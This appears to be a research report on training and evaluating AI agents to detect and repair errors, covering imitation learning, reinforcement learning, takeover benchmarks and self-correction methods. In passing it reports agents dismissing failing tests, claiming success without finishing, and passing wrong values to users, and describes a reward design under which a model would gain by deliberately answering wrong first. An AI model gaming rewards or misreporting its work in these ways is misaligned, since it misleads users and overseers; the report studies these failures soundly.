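# Training AI agents to detect and recover from errors in short episodes

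## What recovery is and why it is taught in short episodes

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several turns, for example by running commands or calling tools. Each turn, it reads an observation, reasons about it and takes an action, until it declares the task finished or runs out of turns. An episode, or rollout, is one run from a starting state to success, failure or a turn limit. Its trajectory is the ordered record of observations, reasoning and actions. A task's horizon is the number of turns or dependent steps it needs. Over a long horizon, an agent will almost certainly make an error. Recovery means repairing the error, or working past it, so that the task still succeeds.

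*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to boot a Linux disc image in QEMU, a program that emulates a whole computer, so that a user could log in to the emulated machine through port 2222. The agent's first launch left a stopped QEMU process behind. On turn 4 it launched QEMU again and got an error because the program could not set up forwarding for port 2222. Xie and colleagues then gave two differently trained models the same machine state and history from that point.

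One model treated the port error as a problem with its launch options and spent several turns changing the display, processor and network settings. It once tried to kill leftover QEMU processes, but its command discarded any error output, and the port error came straight back. The other model worked out that something was already listening on port 2222, looked up the process, and found that it was its own earlier launch. It killed that process and relaunched. The relaunch also failed, because the command specified a processor type that doesn't exist, so the model fixed that and then checked that QEMU was running and the port was open.

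Both models received the error message, so detection (recognising that something has gone wrong) was straightforward. Diagnosis (finding the cause) was harder, and only one model managed it. The last step was repair, which included checking that the fix had worked.

An agent can also detect an error but fail to repair it. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that correctly recognised that its terminal was stuck waiting for the end of a block of text, then sent the same interrupt commands repeatedly until time ran out. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) sorts failed runs by cause. In 3.3% of them, the agent saw failing tests and dismissed them as "flaky" or as old failures. Much more often, the agent didn't notice a problem. It skipped part of the instructions while its own tests passed (42.2%), trusted a few hand-picked checks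 (29.5%), or stopped without checking at all (12.9%).

Noticing an error doesn't guarantee recovery. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A deviation was flagged during 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state. The agents typically replanned their next action but kept the false belief behind it. Because the sample included only failed runs, these figures describe how recovery fails but can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

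### Why repair matters over many steps

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability p, and the agent repairs an error with probability r. A step then does lasting damage with probability p(1 − r), and the chance of success over T steps is

(1 − p(1 − r))^T

With p = 0.02, so that 98% of steps go right, the repair probability makes an enormous difference:

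| Repair probability r | Success over 100 steps | Task length at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 13% | about 34 steps |
| 0.5 | about 37% | about 69 steps |
| 0.9 | about 82% | about 346 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which shows that an agent with constant step accuracy a has a success rate of s on tasks of ln(s)/ln(a) steps. That formula assumes no repair, so here we set a to 1 − p(1 − r) to account for it. Because a depends only on the product p(1 − r), halving the share of errors that go unrepaired has exactly the same effect as halving the error rate.

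This is a toy model, and its assumptions are all somewhat false. It treats errors as independent and equally likely at every step, but errors in a model's history can lead to more errors. It also assumes that repairs take no extra steps. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,403 errors in computer-use and web tasks and found that agents that resolved an error took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on the web. The slowest repairs took 78 and 48 steps respectively, enough to use up a turn limit.

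The formula also assumes that any unrepaired error makes the task fail. In the traces that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they resolved all their errors, 18.0% when they resolved some, and 20.6% when they resolved none. So an unresolved error often makes a task fail, but not always, and fixing only some of the errors didn't seem to help. The comparison is observational, and easier tasks probably lead to both more repairs and more completions.

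Wang and colleagues offer a slightly less strict model, in which an error moves the run from a clean state to a contaminated one. Each step after that carries some chance of repair and some of irreversible failure. If the per-step chance is 3% for contamination and 5% for failure once contaminated, increasing the per-step chance of repair from 0 to 25% raises the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. The parameters are invented for illustration, but the conclusion still holds without the assumption that an error ends the run immediately.

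### Why flawless demonstrations are not enough

An agent trained by copying an expert never sees, during training, the situations its own mistakes create. For example, a good expert doesn't leave a stray process holding port 2222, so the expert's demonstrations don't show what to do about one. This gap between the situations seen in training and those the agent's own actions lead to is called covariate shift.

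*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much a learner's mistakes can compound. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, a mistake at any of T steps may put it in a situation no demonstration covered, where it can keep erring for all the remaining steps. It has up to T chances to make that first mistake, and each can lead to up to T mistakes, so it can make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert. With ε = 0.001, the bound allows 10 extra mistakes over 100 steps and 1,000 over 1,000 steps, or one at every step.

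A follow-up by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, notes that this bound is tight, meaning that some problems really do show quadratic growth. It also introduces a remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which works as a loop:

1. Train a first policy, the learner's rule for choosing actions, on the expert's own trajectories.
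2. Run the current policy and record the situations it gets itself into.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the extra cost of the best policy is at most uTε plus a constant that does not grow with T, so the bound is now linear in T. ε is the error on the situations that the learners themselves reached during training, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and ε = 0.001, uTε is 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps and 1 mistake over 1,000.

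The factor u stays small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps. If the expert can't, for example because the learner has deleted the only copy of a file, u can grow in proportion to T, and the guarantee is no better than before. The theory therefore guarantees a benefit from practising on one's own mistakes only to the extent that someone knows how to recover from them.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition, with experts that could label any situation on demand. Language agents need an adapted version, partly because an expert's advice on a single step is less useful to them than a demonstration of how to continue the task. The bounds describe the worst case, so they don't predict how a particular model will perform.

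### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example outputs, by raising the probability it assigns to each token, or word fragment, of the example. Recovery data poses an awkward problem here. A useful example has to contain the mistake, but the model shouldn't learn to make it. Loss masking gets around this by leaving chosen tokens in the context without training the model to produce them. Xie and colleagues, for instance, minimise

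−Σ log π(yₜ | task, failed history, recovery prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the model's probability for the next token, and the sum runs only over the tokens yₜ that a stronger teacher model wrote while recovering. The learner reads its own failed attempt and imitates only the rescue.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example to copy, a verifier judges whether the attempt completed it, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. For terminal tasks, the verifier is usually a set of tests. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which validation code checks the final state of the environment after the agent stops. This catches agents that claim success without completing the task. Where no test exists, another model can act as judge. *Recovering Policy-Induced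 Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one for desktop tasks and reports 90% agreement with human annotators, so a fair number of rewards are still wrong.

Most of the reinforcement learning in this field uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or some variant of it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO instead samples a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each against the others:

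Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. The advantage Aᵢ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the actions in that attempt, with a cap on how much any one update can change it. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets about +3.87, so rare successes are weighted more heavily. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the group has no differences to learn from.

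### What full-length runs cost, and what "short" means

GRPO needs many rollouts, so training takes a lot of compute when each rollout is long. In the main training run of Xie and colleagues, every update used 160 rollouts, in groups of 16. They capped each rollout at 32 turns, but an update could still take 5,120 turns, each of which involved generating text and executing a command. At 200 turns per rollout, an update could take 32,000.

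Despite all that computation, each run produces only one reward. Standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, even though, as *ECHO* (2026) points out, only a few of the actions in a long tool-use task may support the final answer. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) explains that training therefore reinforces useless actions in successful runs and suppresses useful ones in failed runs. If an agent takes 95 correct actions and then deletes the wrong directory, training discourages all 96. The problem grows with the length of the task, since one reward has to cover more decisions. Credit can be assigned more precisely to each turn, but *PBSD* (2026) notes that estimating it accurately may take many additional rollouts, which adds the computation one wanted to avoid.

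Short episodes help with both problems. "Short" here means that an episode starts at or near the error, or has few turns. One of the failure states in *ReTerm* is 84 turns into a run, and an attempt that starts there doesn't have to generate those turns again. Attempts from the same state also share the same history, so any difference in outcome must come from the recovery itself or from luck. Credit is still spread over the whole recovery, but a recovery is usually much shorter than a task. Of the teacher's successful recoveries that Xie and colleagues kept for training, 87.8% finished within 32 turns.

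Starting an episode partway through a task requires a way to bring the environment to that point. Xie and colleagues pause the virtual machine at the end of a failed attempt and save a snapshot of its running state. Bu and colleagues instead replay the actions that led to the chosen point, after switching off features such as automatic updates that could make the replay turn out differently.

An episode with few new turns may still give the model a lot to read, because the context includes the whole history of the failed attempt. A short episode may also leave out part of the recovery skill. The recovery prompt in *ReTerm* begins by telling the model that its previous attempt failed, so the model has to diagnose and repair the problem but doesn't have to detect it.

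Researchers build such episodes in four main ways. They can plant faults in demonstrations, so that the model learns by imitation how an expert notices and fixes them. They can let the learner run until it makes a mistake of its own, have a stronger model take over, and train the learner on what the stronger model does next. They can restore a saved failure state and let the learner practise from it many times, with the verifier's output as the reward. For the shortest episodes, they use no environment and train a model to revise its own answer to a question.

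## Measuring whether an agent notices and repairs an error

Researchers have to measure recovery before and after training to tell whether any of these methods works. The obvious measure is the recovery rate, the share of runs containing an error that still succeed. Used alone, this rate can be misleading because a worse agent can score higher than a better one.

An agent's recovery rate means little without its error rate, because success depends on both, as in the earlier per-step calculation. Suppose model A errs in 50 of 100 runs and repairs 25 of them, while model B errs in 20 of 100 and repairs 6. If runs fail when an error goes unrepaired and succeed otherwise, A succeeds in 75 runs and B in 86, even though A's recovery rate is 50% and B's is only 30%.

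In real traces, too, an agent with a lower recovery rate can leave fewer errors unrepaired. Duan and colleagues counted 343 errors in 339 desktop runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which repaired 226 (65.9%) and left 117 unrepaired. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, made 271 errors in 343 runs, repaired 165 (60.9%) and left 106.

A stronger agent avoids the easy mistakes, so the ones it still makes tend to be hard to fix. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had six computer-use agents take over their own failed runs on 184 desktop tasks. From a clean start, GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 68.9%. But GPT 5.5 rescued a slightly smaller share of its own failure states (21.7% against 23.7%), and Hu and colleagues note that its remaining failures were harder. Similarly, if training removes a single model's easy mistakes, its recovery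 rate may fall while it gets better at the tasks.

### The takeover test

A fairer comparison gives every agent the same error in the same state. Bu and colleagues built GUI-RobustEval on this principle, for agents that operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The test works like this:

1. Collect failed runs from several agents. Human experts find the root mistake in each run, meaning the action that caused the failure.
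2. Correct any unrelated mistakes that came before it, so that the run contains one known error.
3. Restore the machine to its original snapshot, then replay the corrected steps, the root mistake and the next d steps. The number d is the error depth.
4. Convert the replayed history into the format that the tested agent normally uses, and hand over control.
5. Score two things separately: whether the agent recognises the error when it takes over, and whether it goes on to complete the task.

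*AndroidFlux* (2026) uses a similar procedure for phone agents. The history contains no sign that another model wrote it or that it includes a mistake, so to the agent the task just appears to be in progress.

Because every agent faces the same errors, differences in success must come from the agents or from chance. In *AndroidFlux*, repeated tests of the same model differed by 2 to 5 recovered tasks, about as much as ordinary runs from a clean start, so small gaps between models are weak evidence that one recovers better.

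The drawback of this fairness is that agents face mistakes they might never have made. The format conversion in step 4 may also suit some agents better than others. Bu and colleagues point out that each agent gets the same conversion at every depth, so one agent's trend across depths is more trustworthy than a ranking of different agents. A takeover test also can't show how often an agent will need to recover in practice, because that requires knowing its error rate.

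### Results by depth and type of error

GUI-RobustEval has 1,216 test cases at depths 0, 1, 3 and 5. Bu and colleagues drew them from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Each agent had up to 50 steps, including the replayed ones, and the results are averages over three runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed at each depth. The first column of figures shows awareness, the percentage of cases in which the agent recognised the error on taking over.

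| Agent | Awareness | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 33.9 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 34.6 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4 | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| UI-TARS1.5-7B | 38.0 | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3 | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
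| RoTS-32B | 58.8 | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 |

RoTS-32B is a model that Bu and colleagues trained on recovery data. They work at Alibaba Cloud, which also develops the Qwen models.

Every agent did much worse at depth 5 than at depth 0. OpenCUA-32B fell from 45.5% to 25.9%, a relative drop of 43% (the paper gives 53%, which doesn't match its figures). Bu and colleagues suggest this happens because the extra steps take the machine further from the goal and fill the history with actions that build on the mistake, which can mislead the agent that inherits that history.

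It is unclear what depth 0 means. The construction procedure always includes the root mistake in the replay, but the experimental setup describes depth 0 as a verified-correct prefix only. If the second description is right, depth 0 is an error-free baseline, and the drop from depth 0 to depth 1 shows the effect of the mistake itself. The drop from depth 1 to depth 5, which is from 37.2% to 25.9% for OpenCUA-32B, means the same thing under either description.

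The first two rows show that agents can notice errors about equally well but differ widely in how often they repair them. In the Jedi setup, GPT 5.1 decides what to do and Jedi-7B, a smaller model, works out where on the screen to do it. Awareness is nearly identical with and without Jedi-7B, as one would expect, since GPT 5.1 does the noticing in both setups. But at depth 5, the pair completed 29.1% of tasks and GPT 5.1 alone completed 11.2%. An agent may know which menu it has to reopen but click in the wrong place.

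Success after a takeover depends on skill at the task as well as skill at recovery, so this result doesn't show that Jedi helps with recovery in particular. Accurate clicking helps with every part of a task, and success rates fell by a similar proportion in both setups between depths 0 and 5 (52% for GPT 5.1 alone, 48% with Jedi).

The awareness score probably misses some agents that notice their errors. Bu and colleagues call awareness a prerequisite for recovery, but GUI-Owl-7B recognised the error in only 5.9% of cases and still completed 10.4% of tasks at depth 5. The likely explanation is that the score depends on the agent's first thought after the takeover, so an agent that notices three steps later, or fixes the problem without comment, counts as unaware. The model that judges awareness agreed with human annotators on at least 96% of 200 sampled cases, so the limitation comes from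 the definition rather than the judge. Duan and colleagues had the same difficulty in ordinary runs, where 172 of 725 repaired errors had no identifiable moment of recognition.

Bu and colleagues also sorted the errors into 11 types. The counts below are for the original failed runs, and one run can have several labels.

| Type of error | What the agent did | Count | Average success after takeover |
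|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | Typed the wrong text, often in the wrong place | 21 | 45.4% |
| Incorrect interface element | Chose the wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1% |
| Ineffective action | Did something that changed nothing | 68 | 42.6% |
| Grounding failure | Chose the right action but clicked or dragged inaccurately | 105 | 35.2% |
| Missed step | Left out something necessary, such as saving | 67 | 28.6% |
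| Incorrect tool usage | Used an invalid shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1% |
| Lack of knowledge | Chose a poor strategy for the application | 31 | 22.9% |
| Incorrect parameter | Entered or selected a wrong value | 36 | 22.8% |
| Misunderstood objective | Pursued a different goal | 23 | 16.7% |
| Wrong target | Edited the wrong file, cells or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
| Failure to terminate | Didn't realise the task was finished or impossible | 13 | 11.1% |

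Some of the counts are small, but the pattern makes sense. When a click misses, the next screenshot usually shows that nothing happened, but other errors leave a screen that looks fine. In one case, the agent had to save a system report to the desktop, and it ran the right command from the wrong directory. The report went to the home folder without any warning.

### Using hints to find the stage that fails

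If an agent takes over a task after an error and fails, the result doesn't show whether the agent missed the error, couldn't find its cause or couldn't repair it. Hu and colleagues separated these possibilities by running each agent three times from the same state. In one run the agent got no hint. In another it was told that an earlier step was wrong, and in the third it was also told which step, in which application, and the type of error.

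The three strongest models tested (GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3) recovered from 18.0% of 383 failure states without a hint. Telling them that an error existed raised this to 24.3%, and telling them where it was raised it to 36.8%. So locating the error was a bigger obstacle than suspecting that there was one. But even when the models were told the location, about 63% of attempts failed, so better detection would still leave many failures unfixed.

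Awareness was low here too. Across all six models, agents flagged the inherited error in 19.8% to 37.7% of unaided attempts, even though Hu and colleagues counted recognition at any point after the takeover. Their tasks are longer than those in GUI-RobustEval, and some takeovers come 25 steps after the mistake.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) added a fourth level of help, a description of the error with guidance on how to repair it. It tested 12 models on 129 saved errors from agents that call software tools. In the customer-service tasks, 11 of the models corrected nothing until they got the repair guidance. The other, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 24% of errors unaided, 29% with a warning, 37% with the location and 42% with guidance. Knowing the location seems to help only models already strong enough to work out the repair.

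Dokme and colleagues also scored error correction separately from task completion, and the two results often differed. With repair guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the customer-service errors but completed no recoveries, because it never went on to do what the user had asked for. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, agents passed the task's own tests in 84 attempts but left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place in 40 of them. A benchmark that checks only final success would count all 84 as recoveries.

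The best model completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% with guidance under the strict standard, which requires the agent to both correct the error and complete the task. These figures include errors that no agent could have fixed. Before the tests, Dokme and colleagues tried to establish whether each error could be fixed. They demonstrated a fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and couldn't settle the other 57. With guidance, the best model completed 54% of recoveries on the errors with a known fix, excluding AppWorld.

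### Fresh starts and inherited failures

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test of whether the agents that do best from a fresh start are also the best at rescuing failed runs, as they would be if recovery were just general ability. Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents, had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. It then gave five other models the environment and action history from each failed attempt.

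The five models ranked differently on inherited failures than from a fresh start. Claude 4 Sonnet was first from a fresh start, with 34.8%, but third on inherited failures. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a fresh start but came first on inherited failures. o4-mini had the lowest fresh-start score but recovered much better than GPT-4.1. The workshop paper on the benchmark, *Recovery-Bench* (2025), concludes that resilience to a corrupted context is a distinct measure of performance.

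The average score also fell, from 26.3% to 11.2%, but inherited mistakes probably caused only part of the drop. Letta kept only tasks that gpt-4o-mini had failed, which are likely to be harder than the full set. This selection may also explain some of the change in ranking.

Letta's comparison of different kinds of inheritance avoids this problem because it varies only what the agent is told. Agents did best when they got the altered environment with no account of what had happened. They did worse with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history. The record of the failed attempt mostly distracted these models instead of helping them diagnose the error.

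*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) criticises the part of the Recovery-Bench analysis that compares models by how much their sets of results agree, because that agreement can come from shared failure as easily as from successful recovery. The Recovery-Bench scores are also out of date. By May 2026, the Terminal-Bench leaderboard for a later version of the tasks listed GPT-5.5 at 83.4% from a fresh start. It is not known whether the ranking of current models would change in the same way.

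### Loud and quiet tool failures

In the tests above, the error comes from an agent's own actions. An agent can also do everything right and get a bad result from a tool. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted such faults in 24 multi-step tasks, which involved things like file systems, trading and travel booking. Each faulty run contained one of four faults:

- a timeout
- a tool that had become unavailable
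- a parameter that the tool no longer accepted, as if someone had renamed it
- a wrong value in the expected format, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing

The agent gets an error message in the first three cases, but not when the value is wrong. Six models completed 1,920 runs, of which 1,694 were usable. The rest were unusable, mainly because the agent never called the affected tool.

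| Condition | Treated as a problem | Reached the same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents treated loud faults as a problem in 91.3% of runs overall, and the quiet fault in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked correctly (last row), so some of the apparent detections of wrong values are probably complaints the agent would have made anyway. The rate for the quiet fault is only 32 points above that baseline, compared with about 64 points for the loud ones. The scores also depend on a judge model, which agreed with a human coder in 86% of cases.

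The recovery figures also need a baseline. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Because models vary between runs, two fault-free runs matched in only 63.3% of cases. Recovery from timeouts was 59.6%, which would look like serious damage without that baseline but is 3.7 points below it. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

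The 60.4% recovery rate for wrong values can include runs in which the agent misinformed the user. If an agent reads a wrong fuel level and passes it on to the user, the run still counts as recovered because the environment ends in the correct state.

Three of the six models were reasoning models, which deliberate before acting, and Kraishan paired each with a standard model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Recovery was about the same. Three pairs are too few to support a general claim about reasoning models, but they do show that models can notice fewer faults and still change course more often. Kraishan also tried adding an instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected. In the one pair of models tested, it had no measurable effect on detection.

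It isn't clear from this data how much noticing helps. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't. But wrong values were the hardest faults to notice and among the easiest to recover from by this measure, so the overall rates hide any benefit from noticing. Among runs with the same type of fault, Kraishan found that agents recovered more often when they noticed it. This link weakened and was no longer statistically significant after also accounting for which model was running.

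### Faults inside the model, and paired runs

Faults can also occur in the model itself. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) simulated memory errors by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen weight. The fault lasted for the whole run, so the agent had to repair its errors using the same faulty model that had caused them.

One common result was a malformed tool call. Agents sometimes recovered by noticing that the change they wanted hadn't happened, or by comparing their call with the tool's specification. Qwen3.6-27B still completed the task in 24.4% of affected runs, Qwen3.8-27B in 25.9% and Granite4.1-30B in 3.3%. The paper's table gives these figures as shares of runs, but its text gives them as shares of calls. None of the models recovered from a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its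 output limit. This is partly because the benchmark ends a run when a turn contains no valid action.

These figures are another example of why the recovery rate should be reported with the error rate. Granite has by far the worst recovery rate, but the fault led to malformed calls in only 2.3% of its runs, compared with 61.4% of Qwen3.8-27B's. Going by the table, about 45% of Qwen3.8-27B's runs had a malformed call and went on to fail, compared with about 2% of Granite's.

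Rubey and colleagues don't separate runs that failed because of the fault from runs that would have failed anyway. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, do this by pairing every faulty run with a clean run of the same task under the same random seed. They then count recovery only where the clean run succeeded:

conditional recovery = P(success with the fault | success without it)

Across 2,880 pairs, agents succeeded in 83.5% of clean runs and 39.0% of faulty ones. Among pairs with a successful clean run, the conditional recovery rate was 46.7%. The 39.0% figure is lower only because it includes tasks that the agents couldn't do even without a fault.

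The fault in these runs was a lost confirmation, where the tool carries out the action but the agent gets an error. If an agent renews a subscription and sees a timeout, the obvious repair is to try again, but that charges the customer twice. With simple retrying, 53.3% of faulty runs produced a duplicate action. Sah and colleagues used two small models, and their retry policy was partly built into the software around the model, so the figure reflects the whole system more than a model's judgement. But it shows that an agent can easily notice an error message and still choose the wrong repair.

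## Training a model to correct its own answer

In the shortest episode for practising recovery, a model answers a question in one turn and can revise its answer in the next. Nothing outside the model changes between the turns, and nobody tells it whether its first answer was right. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. Training it takes few resources, because it needs no virtual machine and the verifier only compares each answer with a known solution.

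Asking a model to revise its answer can lower its accuracy if it hasn't been trained to correct itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to fix any it found. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% because the model replaced correct answers with wrong ones far more often than it corrected wrong answers.

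### Why imitation failed

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own attempts. One recipe, STaR, keeps the revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one and trains the model to reproduce them. The other, Pair-SFT, pairs a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, even if the model never revised one into the other. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to show the model when to leave an answer alone. The table gives the results on MATH for these methods and for SCoRe, the method they developed instead, as percentages of all problems.

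| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The extra examples stopped STaR from changing right answers to wrong ones, but they also halved the number of wrong answers it corrected. With the extra examples, Pair-SFT made neither kind of change. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then changes little or nothing.

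The other problem was covariate shift. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of wrong answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own current answers. The same problem appeared with code. The Pair-SFT model was almost as good as the SCoRe model at repairing faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2 (59.8% against 60.6%), but when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

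### Rewarding improvement

Reinforcement learning deals with the covariate shift because the model always practises on its current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second answer in the ordinary way, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow. A model can earn the full reward on its training problems without learning to correct itself, by learning to answer correctly the first time and then leaving the answer alone.

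SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) uses two stages to make the second strategy less attractive:

1. Reward only the second answer, and penalise the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It can't gain much by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to revise.
2. Reward both answers, and add a bonus for improvement.

Leaving aside a small penalty for drift, the total reward in the second stage is

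r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, used α = 10 when they re-implemented the method. With that value, turning a wrong answer right earns 11, being right twice earns 2, being wrong twice earns 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 9.

On those totals, a model would score highest by deliberately getting its first answer wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng saw this exploit in their own code, where a different reward also gave credit for correcting a flawed first answer. The original SCoRe results show little sign of it. First answers improved on MATH, and on the programming benchmark HumanEval they were only slightly worse than the original model's (52.4% against 53.7%).

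SCoRe was the only method in the table to gain much from revising, but on MATH most of its improvement over the untrained model came from keeping right answers. The change in accuracy between the first and second attempts was 15.6 points better than the untrained model's, with 14.4 points from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. Corrections mattered more on HumanEval, where the trained model fixed 15.2% of problems on its second attempt, compared with 7.9% for the untrained model, and its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

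A stronger baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, reached 61.8% on MATH without revision, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempt. Removing SCoRe's first stage reduced the gain from revising from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus instead reduced it to 2.6. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision.

Revision also made better use of a fixed computing budget of 32 solutions per problem. Taking the most common of 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points.

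### What followed SCoRe

Gemini 1.5 is now several generations old, and most newer models reason at length before they answer. They can revise within that reasoning without being asked, but in *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found little self-correction in eight reasoning models. They marked every point at which a model reached a possible answer to a maths problem, then checked whether the reasoning that followed, which they called reflection, changed that answer. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and mostly under 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

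Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models on worked solutions, cutting each solution off after either its first or its sixth candidate answer. Training on the longer versions gave accuracy 4.05 points higher on average, with the same total amount of training text. But 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from corrections. So when a model improves after training on text full of double-checking, that doesn't show it has learned to correct itself. The 0.3-point figure leaves out any error that a model catches before its first candidate answer, so it probably understates how much the models correct themselves.

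Other work trains the model to correct an error at the step where it occurs. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) gives the model a partial solution that ends in a wrong step and trains it to prefer flagging and redoing that step over continuing from it. A first stage, which trained the model to prefer correct steps, raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 55.7% to 57.1% on MATH. Training on 8,416 correction examples then raised it to 58.6%. The newer Qwen3-8B gained only 0.6 points from both stages combined, probably because it corrected itself more often before training.

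Abbasloo and Cheng tested whether SCoRe's training carries over to cases where someone argues with the model. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe, then showed them an answer and another model's argument against it. When the answer was right and the objection wrong, Qwen kept the answer 26.9% of the time with SCoRe training and 30.6% without it. Gemma's rate rose from 7.2% to 7.9% with the training. SCoRe never trains a model on objections, so these results show that the skill it teaches is narrow, not that it fails to teach self-correction.

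The paper's own method has the model argue against its answer, judge whether the argument is sound, and answer again. The reward depends on both the judgment and the answers, with equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a valid objection. After this training, Qwen kept 78.0% of its right answers, but the share of valid objections it accepted fell from 97.0% to 73.4%.

### Solutions that contain a retracted mistake

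SCoRe prompts the model to review its answer after finishing it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to retract a mistake as soon as they make it, without any prompt. They used computer-generated word problems in which some quantities depend on others. For example, the number of backpacks in a school might depend on how many film studios the school has. The typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

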